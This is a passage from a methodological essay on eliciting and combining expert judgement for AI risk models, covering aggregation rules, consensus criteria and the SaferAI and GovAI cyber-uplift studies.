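This was not enough to prevent misunderstandings. Conversations after the workshop confirmed that two experts had misread the question, and Murray and colleagues excluded their answers. A discussion step therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone understands the question, but in an anonymous written study the organisers might have counted both answers without ever learning of the mistake. A longer first discussion devoted only to the wording, before anyone gave an estimate, would probably have caught it sooner.

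Panellists lose some of their anonymity in a discussion, and with it some protection from whoever talks most. It helps if they write down private estimates first, because they can then see whether the discussion has changed their estimates. A facilitator can also ask the person with the most unusual estimate to speak early, before the others have settled on a view, which is close to what Sackman wanted.

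Large panels can't talk together, but they can borrow part of the method. Organisers could hold an optional call after the first round, only to answer questions about wording, and send everyone a written record. Panellists who can't attend wouldn't miss anything, and nobody would have to defend an estimate in front of someone senior, such as a former professor. For disagreements that remain after the final round, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. Forecasting tournaments have also tested whether people can persuade one another.

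### When to stop

Stopping when the answers are stable is better than stopping when the panel agrees. Some organisers wait for agreement, so they keep asking dissenters to reconsider until they give in or leave, and then report the result as agreement. If 40 per cent of ratings changed in the second round and 6 per cent in the third, a fourth would probably add little. The panel may still disagree at that point, perhaps with one camp near 10 per cent and another near 50, and the organisers should report both camps. Pre-filled answers make stability a less reliable stopping rule, because they make a panel look more stable than it is.

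The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, which lets panellists know what they are agreeing to. Sackman observed that convergence typically levelled off after three or four rounds, and he quoted another researcher, Martino, who thought that in many cases there was no advantage in going beyond two. A sensible plan for most studies is to announce a maximum of three rounds and drop any item from the last one if its answers barely changed in the second. This leaves more time for items on which panellists are still changing their minds.

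### Who leaves and who joins

Of the 272 MIT panellists, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds. This is good for such a long questionnaire, but losing the other 58 could still have affected the results. Live workshops lose people too. SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so only seven answered every question.

The European policy Delphi admitted seven new people in its second round. New members can replace lost expertise, but organisers can then no longer treat a difference between rounds as a change of mind. If 12 returning panellists rate a policy at 3 out of 5 in both rounds and seven newcomers rate it at 4, the average rises from 3 to about 3.4 although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers who want to measure convergence or learning should admit newcomers only as a separate group.

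### Time and money

The MIT study took nine months from the first questionnaire to publication, including three months of rounds. Martino's 1972 rule of thumb was about two hours of professional work per panellist per questionnaire. At that rate, three rounds with 272 people would take about 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. Software now handles the posting and tallying, but someone still has to read the comments, or at least check the AI's summaries.

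Panellists' time may cost even more. Lorenz and Fritz note that some specialists charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, paying 20 panellists for two hours in each of three rounds would cost $36,000. SaferAI offered $200 for its two-hour workshop, and some participants couldn't accept payment. The NUREG-1150 study of nuclear reactors was at the expensive end, involving several hundred experts and taking years.

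Lorenz and Fritz propose replacing the experts with language models, which can complete the rounds in minutes. They gave one model several expert personas, showed each persona an anonymous summary of the others' estimates and reasons, and let it revise its own estimates. In tests, the panels' estimates of AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity tasks correlated strongly with the true rates (0.87 to 0.95). In one comparison with human experts, the model panel differed from a human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

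These results are promising for estimates that rely on published information. However, the personas all share one model's training data, so none of them can tell the others about an incident that never became public. A human expert may know of one, and sharing that kind of evidence is one of the best reasons to run a second round. Organisers with little money could use a model panel to test the questionnaire and the feedback, then spend their budget on fewer experts and more time for discussion.

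## Combining the answers and declaring consensus

After the last round, the organisers need to combine the individual answers into a result for the whole panel. That result can depend heavily on the rule they use to combine the answers and on how they define "consensus". Before applying either, they have to make the answers comparable.

### Four questions for one quantity

In the IDEA protocol, a panellist describes what she thinks about one uncertain quantity by answering four questions. This is roughly how SaferAI put them, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

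1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to set their limits close to it, so under the protocol they first think about a very good year and a very bad one. The floor for confidence is 50 per cent because someone who is only 40 per cent confident thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside her range than inside it, and should therefore widen it.

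Organisers have to tell panellists exactly what their range should describe. SaferAI wanted each range to show the panellist's uncertainty about an average, such as the average success rate of one step in a cyberattack, not the variation between attacks. A panellist might believe that criminals succeed against 10 per cent of banks and 60 per cent of small clinics, and still be nearly sure that the average is about 35 per cent. If she answers "10 to 60", she describes the variation, and her uncertainty about the average will look far larger than it is.

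Panellists also choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges aren't directly comparable when they estimate, for example, how many hospitals in a country will have to close for a day next year because of ransomware.

| Panellist | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 40 | 10 | 90% |

A looks more certain because her range is narrower, but she leaves a 40 per cent chance that the truth is outside it. Hemming and colleagues, in their guide to IDEA, describe a simple repair. The organisers pick a target confidence, here 90 per cent, and stretch each side of the range in proportion:

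new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × target ÷ stated confidence

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × target ÷ stated confidence

Dividing the target by A's stated confidence gives 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Her new lowest value is 10 − 5 × 1.5 = 2.5 and her new highest is 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40, so she is about as uncertain as B.

This arithmetic is crude. If A had given 4 as her lowest value and 50 per cent as her confidence, the formula would put her new lowest at −0.8 hospitals, and the organisers would have to cut it off at zero. The formula also probably widens the ranges too little. For a bell-shaped distribution, a 90 per cent range is 1.95 times as wide as a 60 per cent range, but the formula makes it only 1.5 times as wide.

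SaferAI instead fitted a smooth curve to each panellist's answers. Doing this for A would normally mean treating 5 and 30 as her 20th and 80th percentiles, which splits the remaining 40 per cent equally between the two ends, although she never specified that split. Murray and colleagues used a beta distribution for probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. For other quantities they used a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a maximum b and a most likely value m, and whose mean is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6. If the fitted curve for A ran from 1 to 70 with its peak at 10, its mean would be (1 + 40 + 70) ÷ 6 = 18.5. That is nearly twice her best guess, because she thinks a very bad year is possible. An analyst multiplying the number of hospitals by the cost of a closure needs the mean rather than her best guess.

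### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Now suppose that five experts have each given a single probability for some disaster: 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent.

The five experts' estimates add up to 88, so their mean is 88 ÷ 5 = 17.6 per cent. The median is 5 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. The organisers turn each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so that 20 per cent becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and 60 per cent becomes 1.5. They then multiply the odds of all n experts, take the nth root and convert the result back:

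O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = O ÷ (1 + O)

The five odds are about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000041, and the fifth root of that is 0.0835, which converts to a probability of 0.0835 ÷ 1.0835, or 7.7 per cent.

The same five answers therefore give a chance of disaster of about 1 in 6, 1 in 13 or 1 in 20, depending on the rule used to combine them. If the organisers used the MIT study's reference level of 10 per cent, the mean would put this risk above that level and the other two rules would put it below. The table shows how each result changes when one expert changes her answer.

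| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 60 | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| The 60 becomes 90 | 23.6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| The 5 becomes 15 | 19.6% | 15% | 9.6% |
| The 1 becomes 0.01 | 17.4% | 5% | 3.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. In the original panel, one expert supplies 12 of the 17.6 points. Using the mean is defensible if the organisers think that any of the five could be right and have no idea which, because the chance of disaster is then the same as if they picked an expert at random and believed her. It is also sensible if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

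The mean has a practical advantage when panellists spread their belief over several outcomes, because the means always add up to 100 per cent and the medians may not. Panellists in the MIT study did this by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity. Suppose three experts give three outcomes probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent; 30, 60 and 10 per cent; and 10, 20 and 70 per cent. The medians are 30, 20 and 10 per cent, which add up to only 60 per cent.

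The median is the safest choice when some answers may be mistakes. In SaferAI's pilot workshop on malware, experts were told that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of success without a language model, and estimated its chance with one. In the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published, the seven first estimates for the weakest model were 25, 25.5, 27, 28, 30, 35 and 75 per cent, with a mean of 35 and a median of 28. After the discussion, the panellist who had said 75 changed the estimate to 30. The mean fell to just under 28, and the median stayed at 28.

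But the median doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. Answers of 1, 2, 5, 60 and 90 per cent have the same median as answers of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 per cent. If the experts who said 60 and 90 know something the others don't, the median won't show how much higher their estimates were.

The geometric mean of odds suits small probabilities that differ by large factors. It treats a step from 1 to 2 per cent as about the same size as a step from 33 to 50 per cent, because the odds roughly double in both cases. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a report convinces every expert to double her odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean of the probabilities would rise by only about half in this example.

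Its weakness is that if one expert enters 0 because she thinks the risk is negligible, the combined answer is 0 whatever the other four say. Organisers can replace zeros with a small number, but the combined answer then depends heavily on which number they choose, as the last row of the table shows.

Murray and colleagues used different rules at different stages. They gave panellists the median before the discussion, to limit the effect of outliers, and used the mean for estimates by language models. For the final result, they combined the human experts' whole distributions, giving each expert equal weight. Using a robust rule for feedback and another for the result is reasonable, provided the organisers choose the final rule before seeing the answers.

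The MIT study reported only means for the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and when a few estimates are very high, the median can be far below the mean. The claim that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might therefore not hold for the median panellist. The data are public, so this would be easy to check.

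### Weighting experts by test scores

All these rules give every expert the same weight. The classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

The test has about ten questions from the experts' field, and the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four bands. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall in the lowest band for 5 per cent of questions, in each of the two middle bands for 45 per cent and in the highest band for 5 per cent. The organisers compare these figures with the shares they observe, s₁ to s₄:

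I = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)

The mismatch I is zero when the shares fit perfectly, and an empty band adds nothing to it. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least as large by chance. For N questions, this is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I.

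Suppose that, over ten questions, the truth falls in expert A's four bands 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. Her score is about 0.68. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the truth falls outside his 90 per cent range six times. His score is about 0.002.

Calibration alone would reward people who give enormous ranges. Cooke therefore added an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, and it is zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off, often 0.05. The organisers scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and the panel's answer is the weighted mean:

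combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

B would have no influence. If he were the expert who said 60 per cent in the earlier example, and the other four had equal weights, the combined answer would be 7 per cent. If the test had instead given the 60 per cent expert half the total weight, the answer would be 33.5 per cent.

The best evidence for performance weighting comes partly from Cooke himself. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 commissioned studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, which is a generous test. When 80 per cent of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to judge the result, performance weights still won in 26. But the measure used multiplies calibration by information, and the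 performance-weighted panels gave much narrower ranges than the equally weighted ones while being somewhat less well calibrated.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. An engineer choosing the height of a dyke gets little help from a range of 1 to 12 metres, and may accept a slightly higher chance of error in return for a narrower one. Someone who wants to know how bad an AI-enabled attack could be may prefer a wide range.

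Robert Clemen had found earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), that the method did not reliably beat equal weights on questions that had played no part in setting the weights. He left out one question at a time, set the weights on the rest, and tested them on the omitted question. This is somewhat unfair to performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the panel's combined answer to it.

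Luck also affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two such experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.2. If their information scores were equal, one would get 4.5 times the other's weight by chance. The method is much better at identifying poorly calibrated experts like B than at ranking well-calibrated ones like A.

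For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Organisers of a study on cybercrime could use figures from an incident database that hasn't yet been published. But knowing how many ransomware attacks took place last spring is weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance that people lose control of an AI system, and nobody has a set of past cases to test that skill on. SaferAI gave its panellists simple calibration exercises as practice, but gave every panellist equal weight in the result. Equal weighting is a sensible default, and organisers who have good test questions can publish a performance-weighted answer alongside the equally weighted one.

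### When a panel counts as agreeing

Studies that use agreement scales often report whether the panel reached consensus instead of a combined number. The rule for deciding this, called a consensus criterion, varies widely between studies.

For the European policy Delphi, Ojanen and colleagues took their consensus thresholds from an earlier study. They added up the shares of the panel that chose neighbouring points, such as 1 and 2 on a five-point scale. A combined share above 80 per cent counted as high consensus, above 70 as medium and above 60 as low. With 22 respondents in the first round, one person's answer could change the result from high to medium consensus, since 18 out of 22 is 82 per cent and 17 out of 22 is 77.

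The MIT study applied the term "consensus" to its ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but the paper gives three versions of the rule. The methods section requires at least 90 per cent of ratings to lie within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. A supplementary note on design decisions lowers the second figure to 50 per cent. The text on vulnerability, and the captions of the charts that mark which ratings reached consensus, mention only the 90 per cent condition. The marks in the charts therefore appear to be based on that condition alone, but confirming this would require a recount from the published data.

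The difference matters, as three invented panels of 20 people show. Each has a median rating of 4.

| Ratings | European rule | MIT, 90% condition only | MIT, over 50% on the median | MIT, over 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 two, 2 threes, 9 fours, 8 fives | High (85% chose 4 or 5) | Consensus (95%) | No (45%) | No (45%) |
| 1 three, 11 fours, 8 fives | High (95% chose 4 or 5) | Consensus (100%) | Consensus (55%) | No (55%) |
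| 7 threes, 7 fours, 6 fives | Low (65% chose 4 or 5) | Consensus (100%) | No (35%) | No (35%) |

In the top row, 17 of the 20 panelists gave a high rating, split almost evenly between 4 and 5. If the scale measures how vulnerable hospitals are, most readers would accept that this panel agrees they are vulnerable, though it doesn't agree on whether they are "highly" or "extremely" so. The European rule tests for agreement that the rating is high, and the full MIT rule tests for agreement on the exact rating, so a reader who sees only the word "consensus" can't tell which kind of agreement it refers to.

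The panel in the bottom row is more worrying. Its members divide about equally between "moderately", "highly" and "extremely" vulnerable, yet every rating is within one point of the median. Saeri and colleagues explain in their design note that they wanted to rule out this kind of even split, which would count as consensus without the condition about the median.

One of the study's findings probably holds despite the confusion. Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the items where the median actor rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The 90 per cent condition is harder to meet when the median is 5 than when it is 3, because only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, whereas 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3. So the loose rule can't explain why agreement was more common at the extreme. A stricter rule would probably widen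 the gap, since a median of 5 means that at least half the raters chose 5.

The organisers reasonably set no consensus rule for severity, because panellists gave probability distributions and a rule about points on a scale doesn't fit those. So the estimates that have drawn the most attention, the chances of catastrophe, aren't a consensus as the study defines it. The paper departs from that definition in its conclusion, which says that "expert consensus" points towards ways of reducing the risks. Organisers can avoid this inconsistency by writing down one criterion before the first round and using the word "consensus" only for items that meet it.

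### Agreement without accuracy

A consensus criterion measures how close the experts' answers are to one another, not whether they are correct. Experts may agree because the evidence is strong, or because they trained in the same places or read the same reports. Comparing separate methods helps a little. SaferAI checked its human experts' estimates against those of language models, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

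In SaferAI's pilot workshop, two groups with the same material reached different agreements. In the fourth task, the experts imagined a language model able to solve a hacking puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The table shows their estimates of the chance that criminals with this model would succeed in creating malware. It excludes the two experts who misread the question.

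| Group | First estimates | Mean | After discussion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 51.7% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58.3% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33.5% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Members of each group moved closer to agreement during the discussion, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 points. An observer of only one group would have seen experts listen to one another and settle on an answer. Because the two groups' answers conflict, at least one group agreed on a wrong answer.

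Murray and colleagues traced the split to a specific disagreement. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas making real malware involves many connected problems, so success on puzzles is weak evidence that a model would help criminals. Groups this small can't show how common either view is, but the disagreement is informative because researchers could test it by comparing attackers who have a model with attackers who don't.

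Averaging hides the split between the groups. The mean of the five final estimates is 48 per cent, which falls between the two groups' estimates and isn't supported by anyone's reasoning. The median is 55 per cent, but only because group A happened to have three members left and group B two. With three members in group B and two in group A, the median would have been 33 per cent. Murray and colleagues combined the groups in their main result, but they also published each group's estimates and reasoning separately, so readers can see the split.

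Averaging ranges is even more misleading. Suppose one camp is fairly sure that the chance is between 28 and 38 per cent, and the other that it is between 55 and 65. Averaging the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range of 41.5 to 51.5 per cent, which doesn't overlap with either camp's range. Combining the full distributions, as SaferAI did in its later work, gives a result with two peaks, so readers can see that the panel is divided.

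The mean of a divided panel has one good use, which is in calculating expected losses. A decision-maker who has to act today, and who thinks either camp is equally likely to be right, can give each camp half the weight. For groups A and B this gives about 46 per cent. She should still know about the split, because finding out which camp is right may cost less than preparing for a figure halfway between them.

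Evidence cannot settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement over who is vulnerable to a risk is mostly about facts, while disagreement over who is responsible is mostly about values. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by interacting AI systems, which depends on how much blame belongs to someone far back in the chain of causes. If ten panellists rate such a company 1 out of 5 for responsibility and ten rate it 5, the mean is 3, or "moderately responsible", a position none of them holds. Organisers should report how many people took each side and their reasons.

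## Putting expert estimates into a risk model

A panel's combined answer usually covers one quantity. In SaferAI's pilot workshop, for example, participants on average gave criminals with a strong language model a 48 per cent chance of creating malware. That figure alone is of little use to a regulator, because the damage also depends on how many criminals try, how often they try and what each victim loses. A risk model combines such quantities into an estimate of harm, usually for one year.

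### Why a benchmark score is not a risk estimate

AI companies mostly judge how dangerous a model is by testing what it can do, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Cybench, for example, is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them in 2025. That result doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, whether they could get round its safeguards, how well their targets defend themselves or what a successful attack costs. Two equally capable models get the same score even if anyone can download one and only vetted customers can use the other, although that difference in access makes their risks very different.

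The safety policies of the leading AI companies set capability thresholds and list safeguards for models that cross them. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues criticise these policies because, without an estimate of the harm, nobody can work out how much of it the safeguards prevent. Aviation regulators can make that calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying.

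Expert elicitation can connect a model's test score to the harm the model might cause. Organisers describe what a hypothetical model can do, and panellists estimate how much it would change, say, a criminal group's chance of breaking into a clinic's computers. Researchers call this change uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, from using an AI system.

Capability thresholds have the advantage that two laboratories can run the same benchmark and get roughly the same score, whereas two expert panels may give very different estimates of uplift. A company could therefore reasonably keep a capability threshold for everyday decisions and use a risk model to decide where to set it.

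### The six steps of the SaferAI method

SaferAI developed its method for cyberattacks, where much of the harm can be measured in dollars. Murray and colleagues also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but they don't claim that it suits slow, diffuse harms such as job losses.

The work starts with choosing scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. A scenario combines a type of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with a type of target and a type of attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably,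 which left nine. Given that last filter, it is unsurprising that AI raises the risk in most of the nine in their models.

Each scenario has four parameters: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers split the probability into steps, using a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. They give a tactic its own probability only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and an attack succeeds only if every step does. This leaves out partial success, such as stealing half the files.

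The third step is to set the baseline, the value of every parameter when attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers took these values from police and government agencies, security companies and news reports, and one expert reviewed each scenario. The data are poor. Calculating a success rate requires a count of failed attacks, but criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide even successful attacks.

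The fourth is to choose an indicator, a measurable result that stands for what an AI system can do. The researchers looked at about two dozen benchmarks and kept two that current models were still far from completing, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. To rank the Cybench tasks by difficulty, the researchers used the time the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways and an expert checked part of the result. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive an employee, so for that kind of step panellists had to extrapolate from an unrelated skill.

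Panellists then estimate uplift. For each estimate, they assume that a given task is the hardest the AI system can solve and that attackers have full access to the system, then answer the IDEA protocol's four questions about one parameter. With ten parameters and five tasks per benchmark, each panellist makes 50 estimates per round. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time. This is sensible, because raising a probability from 0.85 to 1 can increase the total by at most 18 per cent.

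The last step combines the panellists' estimates by simulation. The computer picks a panellist at random, draws one value for each parameter from that panellist's distributions, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of yearly damage.

Drawing all the values from one panellist at a time preserves the links between that person's estimates. Suppose one panellist expects 50 attacks a year and a 10 per cent success rate, which makes 5 successes, and another expects 200 attacks and a 40 per cent success rate, which makes 80. The average is 42.5 successes. Averaging each parameter first would give 125 attacks and a 25 per cent success rate, or only about 31 successes, because it removes the link between expecting more attacks and expecting a higher share of them to succeed.

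### How changes and errors multiply

An invented example shows the arithmetic without the simulation. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $1 million = $12 million a year

With AI, there are 130 groups, each makes three attempts, and every step becomes a little easier:

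130 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1 million = $46.8 million a year

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 30% |
| First step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Second step | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 16% |
| Third step | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 21% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 0% |
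| Expected damage | $12 million | $46.8 million | 3.9 | |

No parameter rose by more than 50%, but the expected damage is almost four times as high. A panellist looking at any single row might reasonably call the change modest.

The last column divides up the increase using logarithms, because the logarithms of the multipliers add up to the logarithm of 3.9. Murray and colleagues use the same calculation to find which parameter contributes most. The largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A defender could use such a breakdown to decide whether to spend money on making attacks fail or on limiting the damage from those that succeed.

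Errors multiply in the same way. If panellists overestimate all six parameters in the first calculation by 20 per cent, the result is about three times too high (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). Unrelated errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. But panellists who have read the same industry reports are likely to make mistakes in the same direction.

Some errors don't change the ratio between the totals with and without AI. Suppose there are really 300 groups without AI, and AI still adds 30 per cent. The totals become $36 million without AI and $140.4 million with it, and the ratio is still 3.9. A ratio is therefore safer to quote than a dollar figure when the baseline is doubtful. But a regulator who has set a limit in dollars still needs the dollar figure, and mistakes in the uplift estimates still affect the ratio.

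Multiplying also goes wrong if each step's probability ignores the steps before it. If half the groups are skilled and complete each of three steps 90 per cent of the time, while the other half complete each step 10 per cent of the time, the average for every step is 50 per cent. Multiplying those averages gives a 12.5 per cent chance of completing all three steps. The correct figure is 36.5 per cent, because the skilled groups succeed 72.9 per cent of the time and the others 0.1 per cent. Most groups that complete the first step are skilled, so they are more likely than the average group to complete the later ones. SaferAI therefore asks for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. In this example those probabilities are 50, 82 and 89 per cent, and a panellist who forgets the condition will understate the risk.

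A harder problem is that the parameters can affect one another over time. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, and that their forecast of more successful attacks assumes defences don't improve. Victims who lose more money will probably spend more on security. More attackers would raise the total and more security spending would lower it, but a model that multiplies fixed numbers includes neither effect.

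### One parameter: the 2025 pilot

SaferAI first piloted the elicitation step on a single parameter. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would create and install working malware after tricking its way into a large company's systems. The starting figure of 25 per cent without a language model came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts thought that the models available in early 2025 raised the chance to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

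If nothing else in the risk model changed, the existing AI models would add 20 to 40 per cent to the expected damage, and the stronger one would add 60 to 160 per cent. The second range is wide mainly because the workshop's two groups disagreed about whether success at puzzles means much in a real attack.

The experts also wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. They made different assumptions about these details, so some of the spread in their estimates arose because they were in effect answering different questions. Several said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Organisers could test for this by showing half the panel the tasks in random order.

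Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles wouldn't settle the dispute between the groups. They recommended tests that are closer to the harm in question, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. An uplift study would replace part of the experts' judgement with a measurement, though nobody can ethically run one with real criminals and victims.

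### The full study

For the larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts estimated the parameters for one scenario, in which an experienced criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. They gave their estimates in two rounds, following the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. The researchers suggest that this could simply be because a probability can't go above 1. If attackers already complete a step 60 per cent of the time, AI can multiply that figure by 1.67 at most, but a panellist can predict ten times as many attackers. As a result, the total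 depends heavily on the parameters the experts were least sure about.

The simulated totals had a long upper tail, and more than three-quarters of them were below the mean. Someone who reads only the mean will imagine a much worse year than most of the simulations produced. Readers also need the median to see that a small share of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the mean.

A few answers looked odd. One expert estimated a parameter with AI at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. Murray and colleagues suspect that the first expert ignored the baseline. The second answer could also be a mistake, or the expert may have thought the benchmark irrelevant to that parameter, which would be a useful opinion. The experts' written reasons can help show which explanation is right.

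The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if disagreement made them doubt themselves. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. It measures modesty more than accuracy, because an expert who has seen unpublished evidence may be right to be confident in an unusual estimate.

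Language models supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one expert checked them for implausible values. Across all nine, the results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language models' explanation for the decreases, that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which alone can lower an average.

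The mean in the PERT formula depends partly on the highest value. If a baseline runs from $10,000 to $300,000 with a most likely value of $20,000, its mean is (10,000 + 4 × 20,000 + 300,000) ÷ 6, or $65,000. If a language model changes only the highest value, to $60,000, the mean falls to $25,000. The risk seems to have dropped by more than 60 per cent, though the best guess hasn't changed.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the figures will let critics say precisely which estimates they reject. Their caution is justified, since nobody has checked the totals against real losses, and most of the inputs for the nine scenarios came from software. The ranking of scenarios calls for the same caution, because the artefact that lowered two of them may have affected others less visibly.

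### A simpler model: GovAI's study of worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) takes a different approach to decomposition. It covers malware that spreads by itself between computers and destroys or locks data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two best-known cases, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both relied on rare and powerful attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti think that making such tools, which they call elite exploits, is the main obstacle to launching another attack on that scale.

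Their model has three parameters. For each of five classes of attacker, they estimate the probability that the class is able to launch such a worm within a year and the probability that at least one member would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from n classes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose only three classes matter, with annual chances of attack of 10, 10 and 5 per cent. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 23 per cent. Adding the chances would give 25 per cent, which counts a year twice if two classes attack in it. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is about $2.3 billion a year. The calculation covers only the first major attack, because Halstead and Righetti didn't try to model whether it would prompt better security or inspire imitators.

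They wanted to know how much the risk would rise if a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit after three months of full-time work. Their survey gave an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people could do something that mostly only states have done in recent years. The scenario also assumes that companies publish their models for download with no safeguards.

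Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, the researchers invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. A second wave, in December and January, drew thirteen superforecasters and only four experts. The first wave asked about attackers' ability and willingness over three months, while the second asked about a full year to match the annual risk that the model was meant to estimate.

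Under the risk model, the new capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. With the new capability, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

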